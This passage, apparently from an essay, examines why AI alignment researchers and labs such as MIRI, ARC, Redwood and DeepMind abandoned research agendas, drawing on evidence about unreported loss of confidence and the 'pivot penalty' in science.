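| ARC, 2025 | Mechanistic anomaly detection | Competing with sampling | Argument | No | 2–3 years |
| Redwood, 2022 | Injury classifier | Simpler adversarial-training tasks | Evidence | No | Months |
| Redwood, winter 2022–23 | Interpretability | Safeguards for untrusted models | Evidence and argument | No | 1–2 years, but 4–5 to the fullest public account |
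| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | SAEs | Other interpretability work | Evidence | No, but it made a prediction | Under 2 years |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full reverse-engineering | Pragmatic interpretability | Evidence and circumstances | No | About 4 years |
| MIRI, 2020 | Private research begun in 2017 | A search for other plans | Evidence of slow progress | Perhaps, but unpublished | Unknown, since the work was secret |
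| MIRI, January 2024 | Technical research | Policy and communications | Circumstances | No | About 2 years |
| Conjecture, 2022–23 | Several research directions | Cognitive emulation | Circumstances | No | Under 1 year |
| Leahy, 2026 | Cognitive emulation | Campaigning for a ban | Unclear | No | About 3 years |
| Wentworth, by 2023 | Ambitious value learning | Choosing a goal from an AI's own concepts | Argument | Only for much shorter forecasts | At most 2 years |

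None of these researchers published a rule for when to stop pursuing an agenda and then stopped because of it. Christiano came closest, but he had doubts about amplification years before he published his test for algorithms. Wentworth named a threshold and then revised his plan for a different reason. Checking the stated reasons therefore means relying mostly on dates.

### What failed experiments ended

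Experiments in this field have led researchers to end a project more often than they have shown that a method doesn't work. Redwood dropped its injury classifier but still called adversarial training promising. Wentworth and Lorell gave up their image editor but kept the theory behind it. MIRI couldn't tell whether its theory was wrong or its researchers had done the work badly.

A single failed experiment is usually weak evidence against a method, because it also tests the model's size, the data, the researchers' skill and everything else that went into the attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method has a 50% chance of being sound. A first attempt succeeds one time in five if the method is sound, and seems to succeed one time in fifty if it isn't. A failed attempt then lowers the chance that the method is sound only to 45%. Five independent failures would lower it to 27%, but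 few teams try five times, because other work soon looks like a better use of their time. They may be right to move on, but this leaves the method unrefuted with nobody working on it.

The debate experiments were stronger evidence against debate than Redwood's much larger experiment was against adversarial training, because Barnes and Christiano could explain why obfuscated arguments remained a problem after every change of rules.

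SAEs are the other exception. Several teams tried them on many tasks, so a software bug or a bad dataset can't easily explain all the failures. Still, the failures are weak evidence about whether SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts.

### How theories ended

Researchers have mostly given up theoretical agendas in response to arguments, partly because there is seldom an experiment that could end one. Turner came to doubt that his theorems were relevant to trained systems, and ARC couldn't make its question precise. Nobody found a mistake in Turner's proofs or a contradiction in ARC's idea of anomaly detection.

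Turner's second change is an exception, because he still believed in shard theory when he left it. MIRI also lowered the priority of its mathematical work on agents when it shifted to policy work, and the political opening explains that better than any new objection to the mathematics.

### Do groups take longer than individuals?

The table doesn't clearly show that individuals and groups differ in how quickly they changed course. Turner and Christiano may each have taken about three years, and ARC took nearly as long with anomaly detection, but Redwood corrected itself about the classifier within months. Fourteen cases are too few to settle the question. The distinction between individuals and groups is also blurred, because one or two people seem to have led most of the groups' decisions.

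It seems to matter more whether the work produced numbers that outsiders could dispute. Redwood's first report included a figure for the effort needed to find a failure, and a commenter quickly objected to the comparison. ARC's 2022 change doesn't fit this explanation, since it took only about a year and involved no measurements. The ELK report had set out the objections to its own proposals, so ARC didn't have to wait for critics to find them.

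Turner probably changed his mind over a few months, however long Ngo's objection had already been public. In *2019 review rewrite*, a year after his original post on the theorems, he wrote that he remained excited about the post's ideas, formalisms and implications. In September 2021 he was still discussing the theorems on AXRP as part of his research. Early in 2022, he and Pope began to question the classic arguments.

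### Who stayed

In most of these cases, at least one well-informed person knew the same evidence or argument and stayed with the original agenda. Irving kept working on debate, Marks defended SAEs, and Gao still wants to understand neural networks completely.

Someone disagreed with Turner too. When he published *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, a researcher who had also given up impact measures (ways to penalise an AI for large side effects) asked why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Turner asked them to imagine somebody saying, years later, that alignment might not have been solved without his power-seeking work. He thought that didn't sound realistic.

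The other researcher found it plausible that people might use Turner's theory to design systems that had no incentive to seek power, or sought it only within safe limits. They also valued the theorems for persuading others, and had often referred colleagues at DeepMind to Turner's paper because machine-learning researchers take a formal conference paper more seriously than an informal essay. The two disagreed about how useful the proofs were, though neither questioned the proofs themselves, and perhaps about how much a research project has to promise to be worth doing.

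Some people have moved in the opposite direction. One, who wrote *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, joined OpenAI in 2021 and is now excited about agent foundations, which MIRI made a lower priority. According to that history, both MIRI and Christiano assumed that a theory of intelligence would mainly help people build an aligned AI from scratch, and overlooked that it might also help align neural networks built without one. MIRI's worry about time would still apply to that plan, but less strongly, because nobody would first have to find a replacement for neural networks.

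The evidence and arguments seldom persuaded everyone who understood them to change agendas. Those who stayed often wanted something different from the method than those who left. Irving, for example, wanted debate only to be good enough in practice, and Marks valued SAEs for finding problems nobody had labelled, so in both disputes the two sides could agree about the results and still choose differently.

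Researchers who stay with a method usually have a stake in it, so their staying is weak evidence that it works. Leaving despite such a stake is more informative. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, make this point about scientists who disown their own findings. Authors tend to judge their own studies favorably, so if they lose confidence anyway, the case against the study is probably strong. Leaving is weaker evidence when the researcher has a replacement to promote, as Leahy did when he dismissed Conjecture's early research.

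### How many researchers change their minds quietly

Hendrycks said that most people change direction quietly, but nobody seems to have counted how many alignment researchers do so. The closest figures come from the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer and colleagues began after the psychologist Dana Carney announced online that she no longer believed in effects she had reported in a study of "power poses".

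The organisers first asked psychologists to submit signed statements about one of their own published findings that they no longer trusted. The problem had to lie in the study's theory, design or analysis, and the author had to accept responsibility for it. Authors did not qualify if they had lost confidence only because other people couldn't replicate the result. Public comments on the project were overwhelmingly positive, but according to Social Science Space (2021), the organisers needed repeated appeals and more than a year to collect 13 statements.

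Seven of the 13 admitted some form of p-hacking, which means making analysis choices that push a result towards statistical significance, often without intending to mislead. Julia Strand's statement described an accident. She had reported that people needed less effort to follow speech in noise when they could see a circle that pulsed with the sound. She later found that her program had added a delay to the response times whenever the circle was missing, which had produced the whole effect.

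Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously online. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure. Those who had lost confidence described the case for which they felt most responsible. Only 17% of these cases, from about 24 of the 316 respondents, were on the public record.

Of those who kept quiet, 68% said they didn't feel sure enough, 46% that the finding had attracted too little attention to need correcting, 33% that they didn't want to hurt their co-authors' feelings, and 24% that they worried about how others would see it.

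Rohrer and colleagues warn that the sample isn't representative, so these figures may not describe scientists in general. The organisers advertised the survey on social media and mailing lists, including some for people interested in research methods, and anyone troubled by a mistake of their own had more reason to answer.

Losing confidence in a finding is different from changing an agenda. A researcher can stop believing one paper and keep the agenda, or leave an agenda whose results all still hold, as Turner did. Alignment researchers may also disclose more than psychologists do, because they often write about their mistakes on public forums. But if they disclosed changes of agenda at the same 17% rate, the fourteen changes in the table would imply about 68 undisclosed ones. Even at a 50% rate, there would be fourteen undisclosed changes.

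### The price of changing direction

Researchers may also stay put because moving is bad for their careers. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, measured how far scientists move from their earlier work and how often the new work has a large impact. They took the list of journals that a paper cites and compared it with the journals cited in the same author's papers from the previous three years. If $r$ counts the new paper's references to each journal and $p$ counts the earlier ones, then

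$$\text{pivot size}=1-\frac{r\cdot p}{\|r\|\,\|p\|}.$$

The pivot size is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the author cites none of the same journals. For example, an author who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has a pivot size of 0.5.

Hill and colleagues applied this measure to 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, by authors with at least five works. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers that marked larger pivots were less likely to be hits. When scientists published in a broad field that was new to them, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to about 0.7, and Hill and colleagues associate a rise of that size with about a 40% drop in the chance of a hit. The pattern held for younger and older researchers, for small and large teams, and with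 and without grants.

This correlation could arise because researchers whose work is already going badly are more likely to move. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at scientists who had repeatedly cited a paper that a journal later retracted. After the retraction, these scientists moved further from their earlier work than a comparison group did, and had fewer hits. Their situation resembles that of an alignment researcher whose agenda suffers from somebody else's bad result. But a retraction can harm a scientist in other ways, such as by undermining a half-finished project, so the move may not have caused all of the decline.

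The penalty may not carry over to alignment. Ten of the 153 fields with enough papers to judge did not show it, and the three largest of those ten were subfields of computer science. Computer scientists publish heavily at conferences, and the database treats each year's proceedings as a new journal, so a researcher who cites the same conference every year can seem to be changing direction when she isn't. The larger fields of computer science do show the penalty. But much alignment research appears at conferences, and much of the rest is in forum posts, which this measure largely misses.

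Alignment is also young, so someone who changes agenda has fewer years of specialised knowledge to give up. Research on COVID-19 in 2020 offers a rough comparison, because the subject was new to everyone. Larger pivots went with lower impact in about 90% of fields among papers on other subjects that year, compared with about 60% among COVID papers. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty for pivoting in COVID research as a whole, and some of the difference may be noise, since many fields produced only a few COVID papers.

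Citations are a poor measure of what these researchers wanted. MIRI, for example, had little reason to expect that moving to policy would bring it more citations.

If alignment has even a small penalty of this kind, some of the delays in the table may not reflect stubbornness. A researcher who half believes an objection has a practical reason to wait until she is sure. People with less to lose, such as Turner at the end of his doctorate, can move sooner.

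### Missing cases and tidy reasons

Silent changes matter because they probably differ from public ones. If alignment researchers keep quiet for the same reasons as the scientists in the survey, public cases will come mostly from people who felt sure of their decision and whose old agenda was well known.

Public cases may also overstate how often researchers change agendas because of evidence or argument. Suppose that of 100 changes, 50 come from evidence or argument and 50 from money, tiredness or a better job, and that researchers publicly explain 30% of the first group but only 10% of the second. Then 15 of the 20 public accounts would give an intellectual reason, although only half of all the changes had one.

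Employment is another reason for silence. *What just happened?* reports finding no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. It argues that a leader of the field should have spoken up, but accepts that people seldom criticise their employers in public. A researcher who loses faith in an agenda her company pays for has a similar reason to say nothing. But working at a company doesn't always keep people quiet, since Google DeepMind's researchers published their negative results on SAEs.

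The reasons people publish tend to be tidier than the actual decisions, even when the writer is honest. Simine Vazire, one of the 13 psychologists, wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported, picked the results with the sharpest contrast, and settled on the story after seeing them. A researcher explaining why she left an agenda can do much the same with her memories, choosing from many half-remembered doubts the ones that fit the decision she made.

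*What just happened?* describes a similar problem with the reasons people give for starting or continuing work. The future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which the work matters. The author gives an embarrassing example of their own. They reread an old post from a time when hardly anyone in the field criticised AI companies and found that they had strongly downvoted it, they think out of fear of alienating OpenAI. The website had recorded the vote, but most people who leave an agenda have no such record to check their memory against.

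Turner's account became tidier over two years. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, written at the end of his doctorate, the first mistakes he listed were letting social dynamics distract him from his main purpose and trying to catch up with other thinkers. In October 2024, when he reflected on the power-seeking papers, he wrote mainly about an intellectual flaw, their treatment of reward.
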